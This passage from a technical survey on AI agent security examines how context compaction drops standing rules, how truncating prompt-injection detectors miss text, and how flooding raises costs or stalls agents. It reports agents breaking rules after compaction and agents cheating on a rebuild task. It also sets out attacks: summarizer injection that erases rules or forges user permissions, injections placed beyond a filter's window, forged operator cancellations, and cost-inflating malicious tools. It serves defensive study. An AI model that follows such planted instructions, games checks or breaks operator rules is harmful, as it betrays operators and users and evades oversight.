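Large outputs can trigger a compaction that would otherwise have come later or not at all. In the earlier example of a 128,000-token window with a trigger at 80%, compaction starts at about 102,000 tokens. If an agent has already used 70,000 tokens, a single 33,000-token log would trigger it, as would two outputs at Claude Code's default cap of 25,000 tokens.

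Once compaction starts, the bulk text also competes with the rule for room in the summary. This may be one reason Wang and colleagues saw more rules lost from longer histories, although none of that text came from an attacker. Bulk text need not contain any instructions, so a filter that looks for injected commands can miss it. But the attacker can't choose which parts of the history the summary omits.

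Summarizer injection is more precise. The summarizer reads tool outputs, so an outsider can plant an instruction in one to omit the rules. The rules may then disappear even from a summary with plenty of room for them. According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), a study of attacks on agents' memory, compaction prompts typically don't require the summarizer to separate trusted and untrusted sources. Outsiders can also add false permissions this way. In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) found that summaries recorded planted text as the user's own instruction in 87% to 100% of trials with five harnesses. This happened in no trials with four other harnesses that keep each message's source in a separate field.

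Volume or summarizer injection can remove a standing rule, but the agent will take the forbidden action only if someone asks for it or the task leads there. An attacker who controls only tool output would need a second injection to request the action, or a user who requests it in good faith and relies on the agent to refuse.

### Measuring the effect of a lost rule

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested whether an agent still follows a rule after its history has been compacted. Each simulated session begins with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. The agent does routine work until its history exceeds a budget and the harness compacts it. The agent then receives a request for something the rule forbids, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer, along with everything it needs to carry it out. It responds with a single tool call, and a program checks the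 call for the forbidden effect.

Five of the nine tasks involve organizational rules that a model could not guess, such as a $100 spending limit or a requirement to write emails only in English. The other four involve safety norms that models often follow without being told, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Seven models attempted each task three times under each of seven conditions, for 1,323 episodes in total, or 27 per model and condition. The table shows the share of episodes that ended in a violation under five of those conditions, and the other two conditions tested a defense.

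| Model | No rule given | Rule visible | After compaction | Compaction with bulk text | Compaction with fixed injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% | 48% | 59% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% | 7% | 22% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% | 26% | 33% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% | 44% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% | 37% | 37% |
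| Gemini-3.5-flash | 63% | 0% | 4% | 19% | 0% |
| All | 47% | 0% | 30% | 26% | 28% |

The rule lowered violations from 47% to zero, and compaction reversed nearly two thirds of that reduction. In a larger run with five of the models, compaction increased violations by 37 percentage points (95% confidence interval 31 to 43). DeepSeek and Kimi violated the rule more often after compaction than when they had never received it. Chen suggests that the summary makes the pending task look normal, but each figure comes from 27 episodes, so these differences could be due to chance.

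For the compacted episodes from five models, including those with attacks, a language model judged whether each summary still contained the rule. None of the 90 episodes whose summary kept the rule ended in a violation, compared with 38% of the 315 whose summary lost it. Three other judges checked a smaller sample. They often disagreed, and one labeled every summary as missing the rule, but the violation rates based on their majority verdict were almost the same, at 0% when the summary kept the rule and 40% when it didn't.

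Summaries that omit a rule may differ in other ways, so that comparison alone doesn't prove that the missing rule caused the violations. Chen therefore edited summaries by hand for GLM-5.1. The model violated the rule in 60% of trials with a summary that omitted it, and in none after Chen put the rule back into the same summary. GLM-5.1 also never violated the rule with the full history of 5,900 tokens, so length was not the cause.

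### Which rules are most at risk

Compaction raised violations by 50 points for organizational rules but only 6 for general safety norms. The increase was 67 points for the English-only rule and zero for the rule against disclosing a social security number. Training discourages a model from leaking personal data, so the model may refuse even when the rule is missing, but training doesn't discourage an ordinary $150 purchase. A safety test made up of obviously dangerous requests could therefore miss the problem.

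Summaries of real sessions show a similar pattern of omissions. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 269 user instructions from 44 coding sessions. The summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Overall, they kept 81%, far more than the 17% average in Wang and colleagues' tests with planted rules.

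Where the operator puts the rule matters even more. In tests of three models on the five organizational rules, compaction raised violations by 50 points when the rule was a standing instruction from the user, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when it came from a tool output. Violations did not increase when the rule was in the system message, which the harness preserved.

The compaction method mattered for the same reason. Keeping the oldest turn along with the most recent ones led to no violations because the oldest turn contained the rule, while keeping only recent turns led to a 38% violation rate. A harness that protects only the beginning of a session would not protect an instruction that a user gives halfway through, as Summer Yue did.

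Chen deliberately used aggressive compaction. When summaries could be up to 300 words long, 88% of rules survived and 7% of episodes ended in a violation. With a 15-word limit, 23% of rules survived and 28% of episodes ended in a violation. The summaries that Wang and colleagues measured were closer in length to the 300-word limit, but they had to cover histories of up to 100,000 tokens, so neither of Chen's limits represents a long production session. In another of Chen's tests, repeated compaction raised the violation rate from zero to 78% after four rounds.

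### The summarizer and the agent

Harnesses often use the same model to do the work and to write the summary. Chen separated the two jobs for three models, with 15 trials of the organizational rules for each pair:

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

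GLM looked safe in the main experiment because its own summaries kept the rules. It violated them in 53% of trials when given DeepSeek's summaries. The table shows that both the summarizer and the agent matter, although Chen concludes that violations depend only on the summarizer. The violation rate averaged across agents was 9% with GLM's summaries and 60% with DeepSeek's. Averaged across summarizers, it was 29% with Claude as the agent and 55% with DeepSeek. An operator could reduce the risk by choosing a different model to write the summaries, provided someone has tested that model in the same harness. GLM did worse with LangMem, a memory library for agents, violating the rules in 70% of trials.

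### Whether an attacker adds to the harm

In Chen's pooled results, the violation rate was 30% after ordinary compaction, 26% with bulk text and 28% with a fixed injection. These results don't show any added harm from an attacker, although Chen describes compaction as a weakness that an attacker can exploit.

The experiment's design explains much of the result for volume. The harness compacted the history in every one of these episodes, with or without an attack, so the experiment could not measure the most direct effect of bulk text, which is to cause a compaction that would not otherwise have happened. Bulk text could only crowd the rule out of the summary, and on average it did not. Chen did not test an attack that forces compaction on a session that would have ended without one, for which the fair comparison would be the 0% rate for a visible rule.

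Some individual models did worse under attack. Bulk text raised Gemini-3.5-flash's violations from 4% to 19%, and the injection raised GLM-5.1's from zero to 22%. These percentages represent very few episodes. Gemini's violations rose from one in 27 episodes to five, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 19% of the time. GLM's increase, from zero to six, is harder to attribute to chance, but it is the largest of 14 comparisons. Claude's violations fell by a similar amount, from 19% to zero, under both attacks.

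The case for summarizer injection is stronger when the attacker can try several versions. Chen tested six strategies for persuading the summarizer to omit the rules, using three models and only the organizational rules. The table sets the results beside each model's rate when it wrote and used its own summaries in the previous experiment:

| Model | No attack, from the previous experiment | Bulk document, no injection | Fixed injection | Best injection found |
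|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 85% | 95% | 100% |
| GLM-5.1 | 7% | 40% | 55% | 85% |
| Claude | 47% | 40% | 0% | 65% |

GLM is the clearest case, with rule loss rising from 7% to 85%. Bulk text accounts for part of that increase, since a long document with no injection already produced 40%. DeepSeek lost the rules so often without an attack that an attacker could add little. For Claude, Chen emphasizes an increase from 0% to 65%, but that compares a failed injection with a successful one. Compared with no attack, the increase is 18 points, and that figure comes from separate runs with few trials.

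The last column shows the highest rate among the strategies tried. Chen chose the best strategy using the same tasks on which that rate was measured, so it probably overstates how well the chosen text would work elsewhere. Injections tuned to DeepSeek or GLM succeeded at least 75% of the time against the other, but only 10% to 20% against Claude. An attacker would therefore benefit from knowing which model writes the summaries, and could rehearse on a private copy of the harness if it is open source.

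### Three ways a rule can fail

Santos-Grueiro studied the prompt itself rather than the agent's response to it, and distinguished three types of failure. In eviction, the rule is missing. In semantic weakening, a summary keeps a similar rule that permits what the original forbade. In misbinding, the wording remains but applies to the wrong thing. For example, a rule against deleting "this repository" may seem to protect a different repository once the harness has removed the message that identified the original one. Santos-Grueiro found much less evidence of misbinding than of the other two.

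To see when rules are lost, Santos-Grueiro replayed recorded histories from two agent frameworks. Microsoft's AutoGen supplied 1,672 points at which an agent working on customer-service tasks called its model. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, supplied 324 such points from five programming tasks. The replay put a rule either in protected system text or in an early message of the ordinary history, then calculated whether it would survive as the pressure, ρ, increased. It did not call any model. The table shows how often the rule survived intact:

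| How the framework shortens history | Where the rule was | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.75 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, token limit | System text | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AutoGen, token limit | Ordinary history | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoGen, keeps both ends | Ordinary history | 43% | 26% | 15% | 0% |
| OpenHands, drops old events | Protected text | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
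| OpenHands, drops old events | Ordinary history | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenHands, summarizes | Ordinary history | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Protected rules survived at every pressure level tested. Rules in ordinary history disappeared or, where OpenHands summarized that history, reached the model in weakened form. Two configurations with no length limit kept every rule, but only by exceeding the budget.

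AutoGen lost most of the unprotected rules when the data filled only half of the nominal budget, so a rule can be lost even when ρ is low. Keeping both ends of the history worked perfectly in Chen's experiment but failed here, probably because Chen's rule was in the first turn, while this one was in an early message outside the part the framework kept.

### Why a missing rule need not lead to a violation

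Santos-Grueiro then tested whether agents misbehaved when pressure removed their rules. Five models completed 90 trials with a neutral final request, such as finishing a maintenance job. None of the 90 responses proposed a forbidden action.

The lack of violations is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because the rule was missing or damaged in only 20 trials. Zero violations in 20 trials is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 14%. Of the 90 responses, only 60 completed the task safely, while 21 were malformed and nine were unnecessary refusals.

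Three differences in design help to explain why Chen found 38% and Santos-Grueiro found none:

| | Chen | Santos-Grueiro |
|---|---|---|
| Final request | Asks for the forbidden action | Asks the agent to finish the job |
| Other hints of the rule | Few for an arbitrary company rule | Indirect hints in the tool descriptions in every trial |
| Episodes with the rule lost or damaged | 315 | 20 |

A supplementary test by Santos-Grueiro suggests that the request affects how often an agent violates a missing rule. The test paired trials in which the rule was visible with trials in which truncation had removed it. There were no violations when the rule was visible, and five in 48 trials when it was missing and the request was neutral. In four of those five, the agent disclosed information from a document that it should have withheld. When the request conflicted with the missing rule, there were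 11 violations in 48 trials, or 23%, which is much closer to Chen's result. The two ways of building the prompt may also have changed text other than the rule, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of removing it.

For a violation of this kind to occur, the summary must lose the rule, a request or temptation to break it must arise, and the agent must go ahead. In Chen's runs with five models, every episode included a forbidden request. Summaries lost the rule in 78% of compacted episodes, and the agent complied with the request in 38% of those episodes, which gives a violation rate of 30%. If only one session in 20 included such a request, the same figures would give a rate of about 1.5%. The inbox experiment is consistent with this, since 47 of the 75 sessions that lost the user's rule had no deletions.

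Salle and colleagues show why the order of events also matters. Their agents had to rebuild an existing program and were forbidden to copy it, use the internet or base their code on the original. On average, the first summary omitted about one of these three rules, and the tenth about two. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.7, even though the prompt for the summary asked for constraints that should persist. But in the runs where agents cheated, the cheating began before the first summary, so the loss of a rule could not have started it. The researchers suggest that cheating may instead cause the omissions, because an agent that is already breaking a rule has little reason to restate it.

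### Pinning the rules

In Chen's version of pinning, the harness inserts each rule word for word after every compaction and checks that the new prompt still contains it. Violations fell to zero in all seven models, with and without the two attacks. The pinned text took about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history.

Pinning did not make agents too cautious. Chen gave three models permitted versions of the same actions, such as a purchase under the spending limit. The models completed 99% of these with pinning and 90% when the rule was in the uncompacted history. A prompt that marked outside text as untrusted did not help, because it could not restore a rule missing from the summary.

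Pinning is vulnerable to forged operator messages. When a message near the end of the prompt claimed to come from the operator and cancel the pinned rules, 17% of episodes ended in a violation. Adding a statement that no later text could override the rules reduced this to 10%. With 60 episodes in each group, this is a drop from ten violations to six, so the benefit is uncertain. A false cancellation that arrived in a tool output and then passed through the summarizer succeeded in only 2% of episodes.

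Chen argues that a complete solution needs a channel for operators that outside text can't imitate. For example, operators could change rules only through a settings page that the model never reads. Software can also compare a summary with the messages the user sent. Dabirsiaghi's check of this kind caught 77% of instructions falsely attributed to users and wrongly relabeled 2% of legitimate content.

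Pinning a rule doesn't help if the model ignores it. In Santos-Grueiro's tests with three small models, 41% of responses proposed a forbidden action when the rules were pinned, compared with 25% when the harness truncated the history without pinning them. For six commercial models, placing the exact rules last lowered the rate from 28% to 14%, but with only a general reminder to follow the rules, the rate was 31%. These prompts held at most 512 tokens, so the percentages may not apply to ordinary agents, but they suggest that the harness should insert the rule itself and not just a reminder.

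### Reserving room and stopping on overload

Pinned rules also take up space, and an operator may have more of them than fit. Santos-Grueiro recommends reserving a fixed part of the budget for rules and leaving the rest for tool outputs and other data. The harness inserts the rules first and shortens only the data, so bulk tool output can't displace a rule. A reserve of 2,000 tokens would hold about 42 rules as short as Chen's, but not a 79,000-token company handbook.

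The harness also needs to check before each call that all the relevant rules fit. Santos-Grueiro simulated 48 cases, many of them deliberately overloaded:

| Method | Continued with rules missing | Stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Insert the relevant rules, without checking | 25 | 0 |
| The same, with a slightly larger budget | 20 | 0 |
| Insert the relevant rules, after checking that all fit | 0 | 25 |
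| Insert every rule on file, after checking that all fit | 0 | 48 |

More room helped a little, but the check eliminated the silent failures by stopping the agent. Requiring every rule on file to fit stopped the agent in all 48 cases, even though the relevant rules would have fitted in 23 of them.

Selecting the relevant rules is hard because the model has not yet chosen its action. Santos-Grueiro suggests including the rules for every action the available tools allow, even if some prove unnecessary. When the rules don't fit, the harness can divide the task, request a larger budget, ask a person to decide, or block actions that affect the outside world. It should not summarize the rules to make them fit, since that could weaken them.

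Rules should also name exactly what they protect, for example by using a repository's fixed identifier instead of "this repository". Santos-Grueiro combined these measures in a design called ControlCapsule but measured no advantage over inserting the exact rules and checking that they fit.

### Enforcing rules when the agent acts

Software can also check each action just before the harness carries it out. A spending limit, for example, becomes a test of the price in the purchase request. This check works the same way whether the summary kept the rule, weakened it or lost it. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) argues that instructions in a prompt can guide a model but can't guarantee compliance, and that operators should use firm controls wherever they can define a rule concretely. In Santos-Grueiro's simulations, such a monitor blocked every forbidden action that its rule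 format could express, including those that models proposed while the rule was still visible in their context.

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) wrote four such checks for a simulated airline's service agent. One blocks the cancellation of ineligible bookings. The agent, running on GPT-4o-mini, completed 42.0% of its tasks correctly with the checks and 29.6% without them. The checks helped because the airline's tools would otherwise carry out forbidden changes without an error. Nearly all the gain came from the cancellation check, which was right every time it blocked an action. Another check was right only 5% of the time, so operators need to test the checks as well as the agent.

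Writing checks by hand takes work. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a language model to turn written policies into checks, then ordinary software to reject or repair faulty ones. The policy was in the agent's prompt throughout. Without the checks, 66.3% of an airline agent's changes violated the policy, or 36.8% under a more lenient reading of the rule on confirmation. With the checks, the figure under the strict reading was 2.6%. For a retail agent, it fell from 30.8% to 6.9%.

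These results are a reason not to rely on pinning alone. In Chen's main experiment, agents with the full history never broke the rule, but each session had only one short rule and one request to judge. An agent that must apply a full policy over a long conversation can break it often, even when nothing is missing from the prompt.

Automatically written checks can fail badly too. One draft rule required the agent to verify a customer's identity before any action, but also blocked the tools it needed to do so. Only 10 of the 79 draft airline rules and 5 of the 53 retail rules passed the review. Even sound checks can block legitimate work. In a separate test with a simulated bank, the checks reduced the attack success rate from 46.5% to zero, but the completion rate for ordinary tasks also fell, from 79.2% to 70.8%. One legitimate payment failed because the payee's account number appeared only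 in a bill the agent had read, which is also how an attacker's account number might appear.

A check of this kind can use only data available to the software, such as the details of a tool call or the state of a database. It can enforce a ban on deleting files without approval if the approval is recorded outside the conversation. It can't judge whether an email is tactful or a summary is fair, so rules that require such judgments must still reach the model intact.

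## Security filters that read less than the model does

Operators can also check each tool output with a prompt-injection detector, a small model trained to recognize injected instructions, before the output reaches the main model. If the detector's score passes a threshold, the harness drops the output or stops the agent. Most detectors can read far less text at once than the model they protect.

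Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran 15 detectors with the settings that their documentation specifies:

| Inspection window | Cut off longer text | Split longer text into segments |
|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | PIGuard, JasperLS, TestSavant-L, Prismor, three ProtectAI models | Meta's three Prompt Guard models |
| 1,024 tokens | None | Sheltron |
| 2,048 tokens | Horizon-Labs, Wolf Defender, Qualifire Sentinel, Sentinel v2 | None |

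Eleven of the 15 filters ignore everything past a fixed point. They would read only the first 2% or 8%, depending on the filter, of a 25,000-token tool output (Claude Code's default cap for MCP tools). Liu also had two general-purpose models judge tool outputs, but gave them only the first 6,000 characters, about 1,500 tokens. The unread part includes the end of the output, where injections tended to work best in most of the position tests described earlier.

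The harness can make the mismatch worse when it truncates output. Suppose a command prints 8,000 characters. The detector reads the first 2,000, and the harness then keeps the last 5,000, as Vercel recommends for shell output. The model would read only text that the detector never examined.

### Detection inside the window

Liu tested whether a detector's score on one benchmark predicts how it performs on an agent's tool outputs. Two of the three benchmarks simulate agents at work. AgentDojo covers office tasks, travel and banking, and τ-bench covers customer service. Liu collected harmless outputs by running the correct tool calls for each task with no model or attacker involved. Liu then planted injections, repeated the calls and labeled every output that changed as injected. The third benchmark, BIPIA, puts injections into emails, tables and code.

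The last three columns show the share of injections caught when the threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless texts. The false-alarm columns use each detector's default threshold.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
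| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

A filter's high score on one benchmark is a poor predictor of its scores on others. PIGuard was the best of all 15 on BIPIA and nearly useless on AgentDojo. Its developers had trained it on 1,116 BIPIA inputs and on 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but those 53 were in the training data as short prompts instead of tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing those attacks and 55.8% of the outputs containing attacks it had not been trained on. Training on the same form of text seems to matter more than training on the same attack.

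False alarms were more consistent between the two agent benchmarks, and an operator can measure them with little effort on an agent's own outputs. Some are absurd; for example, PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a message confirming a password change.

The detection rates are upper limits, because the attacks were not adapted to the detectors and Liu chose each threshold on the same harmless texts used to measure it. Liu also did not vary text length. A detector that truncates its input misses any injection past its window, however well it scores. If an injection were equally likely to appear anywhere in a 25,000-token output, Horizon-Labs would read it 8% of the time and, at its AgentDojo rate, catch it about 7% of the time. An attacker who chose the position could lower that rate further.

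### Scanning long text in segments

The obvious repair is to split the text, scan every segment and give the whole text the highest score that any segment received. Sheltron and the Prompt Guard models work this way. The cost is more false alarms, because each segment is another chance for one. If the detector wrongly flags a harmless segment with probability f, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n segments is:

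P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A harmless text of 100,000 tokens makes 196 segments of 512. With f at 0.1%, the chance of a false alarm is 1 − 0.999¹⁹⁶, or about 18%. Larger windows reduce the number of segments:

| Window | Overlap | Segments in 100,000 tokens | False alarm, f = 0.1% | False alarm, f = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | None | 196 | 18% | 86% |
| 1,024 | None | 98 | 9% | 63% |
| 1,024 | 256 | 130 | 12% | 73% |
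| 2,048 | None | 49 | 5% | 39% |

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% is realistic only for the best detectors on ordinary prose. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model flagged 0.1% of 7,504 short passages from emails, web pages and code documentation. On AgentDojo's tool outputs it flagged 0.6%, a rate that would give a 69% chance of at least one false alarm over 196 segments. Horizon-Labs flagged none of the 339 AgentDojo outputs, but a sample of that size can't rule out a rate of nearly 1%.

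Errors are not fully independent, because segments of one document resemble each other. AgentDojo, whose tasks averaged 3.5 tool outputs, provides a rough check. If errors were independent, PIGuard and ProtectAI v2 would each have blocked about 71% of tasks, but they blocked 60% and 69%, respectively. When errors cluster, fewer documents raise an alarm, but certain kinds raise one almost every time. PIGuard flagged 24.6% of passages from README files, many of them full of tables, badges and links. Removing the markup lowered the rate to 5.6%.

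An operator can raise the threshold to compensate, but the detector then misses more attacks. To keep false alarms at 1% for the whole 100,000-token text, the detector could falsely flag only about one in 20,000 segments. Even a much smaller adjustment can make a detector miss most attacks. In Liu's results, PIGuard caught 73.1% of AgentDojo injections at its default threshold and flagged 20.0% of harmless outputs. With the threshold raised to limit false alarms to 1%, it caught 2.1% of the injections.

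Splitting can also divide an injection between two segments, so that neither half looks suspicious. Overlapping the segments reduces this risk. Sheltron's 1,024-token segments start 768 tokens apart, so any passage of up to 256 tokens appears whole in at least one of them. The overlap adds about a third more scanning, and it doesn't help if the parts of an attack are far apart.

### Keeping only the relevant text

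MINE, the filter that Phan and colleagues built, avoids the inspection window in another way. It processes the whole text one sentence at a time and keeps what is relevant to the user's question, without trying to recognize attacks:

1. It splits the text into sentences and joins short ones until each span has at least 50 characters.
2. An embedding model turns the question and each span into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
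3. Every span starts with the same weight, and the weights add up to 1.
4. MINE scores the weighted set of spans. The score rises with relevance to the question and falls as the spans' meanings become more scattered.
5. It adjusts the weights 20 times to raise the score.
6. It keeps the spans with the highest weights, 5 from a short text or 40 from a long one, and puts the most relevant first. The model is told to answer from these spans alone.

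The score in step 4 is:

score = −½ ln(1 − s²) − 0.4 × Σ wᵢdᵢ²

Here s is the similarity between the question and the weighted average of the spans, wᵢ is the weight of span i, and dᵢ is its distance from that average. Raising s from 0.6 to 0.8 increases the first term from 0.22 to 0.51. An injection unrelated to the question lowers s and increases the spans' scatter around the average, so its weight shrinks. Scoring the spans together works better than ranking them separately. With Llama-3.1-70B on short texts, keeping the five spans most similar to the question let 7.6% of attacks succeed, compared with under 1% for MINE.

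Phan and colleagues compared MINE with other defenses on the 694 matched pairs of short and long texts described earlier. The table gives averages over five types of injection for Llama-3.1-70B:

| Defense | Correct answers, short | Correct answers, long | Successful attacks, short | Successful attacks, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 70% | 76% |
| RAGDefender | 37% | 23% | 52% | 81% |
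| MELON | 30% | 23% | 14% | 11% |
| INDIRECT-PIA | 69% | 72% | 0% | 0% |
| MINE | 92% | 89% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

RAGDefender groups passages by similarity and removes suspicious ones without considering the question. It did much worse on longer texts, probably because it had many more passages to choose from. MELON runs the model again with the user's request hidden and raises an alarm if the model behaves the same way. INDIRECT-PIA, a detector trained on labeled attacks, stopped every injection at both lengths. But when the injection imitated a natural change of subject, correct answers fell to 4% on short texts and 20% on long ones, a failure that a security team would miss if it tracked only successful attacks.

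MINE kept eight times as many spans from the long texts, so its stability is not purely an effect of length. On long texts with no injection, MINE and the model together took 0.78 seconds, compared with 2.06 for INDIRECT-PIA.

These tests suit MINE unusually well because the researchers kept only questions that a single sentence could answer. An agent that has to summarize a contract or add up every unpaid invoice needs far more of the text, and 40 spans of 20 words each are only about a fifth of a 4,000-word document. MINE also assumes that injections are off-topic. Against the on-topic attack described earlier, correct answers on long texts fell to 65%.

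For tool outputs, Phan and colleagues changed the method so that it splits structured data at commas, preserves the original order and keeps most of the spans. In 510 simulated cases, among runs with a usable response, this lowered the success rate of attacks on Llama-3.1-70B from 96.5% to 2.1%. The share of runs with a usable response also fell, from 98.8% to 90.2%.

### Length limits in shipped products

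*The sorry state of skill distribution*, a June 2026 report by the security company Trail of Bits, found that a length limit let a harmful agent add-on pass a marketplace's scanner. Adversa AI's *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* reported in April 2026 that a permission check in Claude Code was weaker for commands above a fixed length.

The Claude Code weakness is probably fixed, although the evidence is indirect. Adversa AI added to its report on April 4 that version 2.1.90 had "seemingly fixed" it. However, the release notes, reproduced in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.90*, list the fix under PowerShell, a Windows command shell, while the report concerned Bash, the usual shell on Linux. Later changes are more relevant. Ishikawa (2026), in *Claude Code v2.1.213 to v2.1.214 Major Updates*, reports that since July, commands over 10,000 characters always require confirmation.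 Anthropic (2026) wrote in its August release notes that part of a Bash command can no longer be hidden from permission checks.

Both limits have ordinary explanations. Trail of Bits says the cost of running models encourages scanners to read shortened text. In Claude Code, analyzing every part of a long command had frozen the interface. Adversa AI blames token costs, but the check it describes is ordinary code that compares commands with a list and uses no tokens. Such comparisons take little enough computation to run on the whole command. Adversa AI recommends running them first and limiting only the slower analysis. Its simplest suggestion is to refuse any command that exceeds the limit.

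### Refusing what the filter did not check

A harness can close the gap by passing on only text that the filter has inspected and blocking text when a check runs out of room or time. The filter therefore has to run after the harness shortens an output and cover everything that remains. If the text is still too long, the harness can scan it in segments or give the model only the inspected part, with a notice that the rest was left out. It can then inspect further parts as the model requests them.

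Asking a person is a weaker fallback than refusing because it works only if someone is there to answer and can see the whole request. Claude Code now partly addresses both problems. Since October 30, 2026, users have been unable to approve a call from its list of recently blocked calls if they can't read the call in full, according to Anthropic's changelog. Since November 6, operators have been able to set the harness to deny calls that would otherwise wait for approval. Developers who add their own checks can also choose to block an action when the check itself fails, instead of letting it run.

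The rule works poorly for legitimate long documents. With a 512-token detector that can't split its input, a strict harness would refuse any text longer than about 380 words, including most contracts and many web pages. Passing on only the inspected part would avoid the refusal but leave the model with 2% of a 25,000-token output, and such cuts can cause serious losses. Scanning in segments preserves the text but raises more false alarms. If the false-alarm rate is 18% per 100,000-token document, an agent that reads five harmless documents of that length has a 62% chance of at least one alarm.

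A session can also become too long for a safety classifier to read. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) records that Claude Code had been asking for permission when this happened. Anthropic treated the extra prompts as a bug and removed them in April.

Operators can limit how much text a false alarm removes by withholding only the flagged segment. A 512-token segment is about 0.5% of a 100,000-token document, though the model needs to be told that text is missing in case it held the answer. Operators can also require a second check to confirm each alarm, but an attack then gets through if either check misses it. The general-purpose models in Liu's study caught only 54% to 78% of the injections on the agent benchmarks at a 1% false-alarm rate.

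When a task requires a document too long for any filter to scan in full, the harness can limit what the agent may do after reading it. If the agent can answer questions but can't send messages, delete files or make payments, an injection could still mislead it, but the agent would have far fewer ways to act on the injected instructions.

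## Flooding as a way to raise cost or stop the agent

A long document that contains no instructions can still do harm by running up the operator's bill or stopping the agent. Restricting what the agent may do after reading the document doesn't prevent either harm.

### Why one large output costs so much

Providers charge for every token a model reads, and the harness resends the history at every step. For a task of N steps, the total is:

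total input = N × b + Σₜ sₜ × (N − t)

Here b is the text that appears in every prompt, such as the tool descriptions, and sₜ is the number of tokens that step t adds to the history. Each of the N − t later calls reads those tokens again.

A 30-step job with 15,000 tokens of fixed text and 2,000 new tokens per step uses 1.32 million input tokens, of which 450,000 come from the fixed text and 870,000 from the growing history. If a tool returns an extra 100,000 tokens at step 3, calls 4 to 30 all include them, which adds 2.7 million tokens and triples the total to about 4 million. The same output at step 29 would add only 100,000 tokens, so an attacker gains most by flooding early.

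At $3 per million input tokens, a price consistent with the Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs that Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) give in *Clawdrain*, the extra text would cost $8.10. Caching reduces both the cost and the wait, because the provider reuses its computation for the unchanged beginning of the prompt. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the extra text would cost about $1.08, including $0.30 for the first reading.

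Long sessions depend on this discount. In August 2026, Willison published usage figures for a 52-minute Codex session that would have cost $23.28 at full API prices. The model read 700,700 new tokens and 32.5 million cached ones, about 46 cached for every new one.

A cached token takes up as much of the context window as any other, so caching doesn't prevent dilution or overflow. Caching also makes a flood harder to clean up. If the harness deletes a large output from the middle of the history, the text after it no longer matches the cache, and the provider has to process that text again.

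### How a flood stops an agent

If a tool's output exceeds the context window, the provider may reject the next request. Retrying the same request will fail again, but the harness may recover if it compacts the history.

But compaction can lead to a loop. Suppose the harness compacts at 102,000 tokens, the compacted history takes up 45,000, and the task requires a 60,000-token file. Reading it brings the prompt to 105,000 tokens and triggers another compaction. If the summary omits the detail the agent needed, the agent may fetch the file again. Each cycle uses about 150,000 input tokens, 105,000 to write the summary and 45,000 to request the file, so ten cycles would use 1.5 million without progress. Claude Code's limit on repeated compaction would end the loop, but the task would remain unfinished.

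Dong and colleagues built a malicious skill, or add-on, for OpenClaw. Its instructions make the agent complete several pointless verification stages before it gets an ordinary result. In the most demanding version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 filled its context window, and the harness compacted the history. The agent used 310,394 input tokens, about five times the usual number, and never returned the expected result. The estimated cost was $1.01, compared with $0.19 for a normal request.

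### A tool that prolongs the task

An attacker who wants to run up a bill may prefer the task to succeed, because a correct answer gives the user little reason to investigate. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, built malicious tool servers that return the correct result only after the agent has called the same tool several times, with long, useless text in each call. They used an automated search to refine the wording of the tool's messages.

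They tested six models on 464 simple requests from two benchmarks, ToolBench and BFCL. Each request needed only one tool. The table shows the average number of tokens the model wrote per request, normally and under attack:

| Model | ToolBench | Increase | BFCL | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 260 → 81,830 | 315× | 195 → 77,052 | 395× |
| Qwen-3-32B | 638 → 65,273 | 102× | 770 → 67,585 | 88× |
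| GLM-4.5-Air | 634 → 63,694 | 100× | 389 → 67,656 | 174× |
| Mistral Large | 127 → 61,354 | 483× | 87 → 57,255 | 658× |
| Llama-DeepSeek-70B | 197 → 65,546 | 333× | 157 → 68,464 | 436× |
| Seed-32B | 1,298 → 85,037 | 66× | 950 → 90,298 | 95× |

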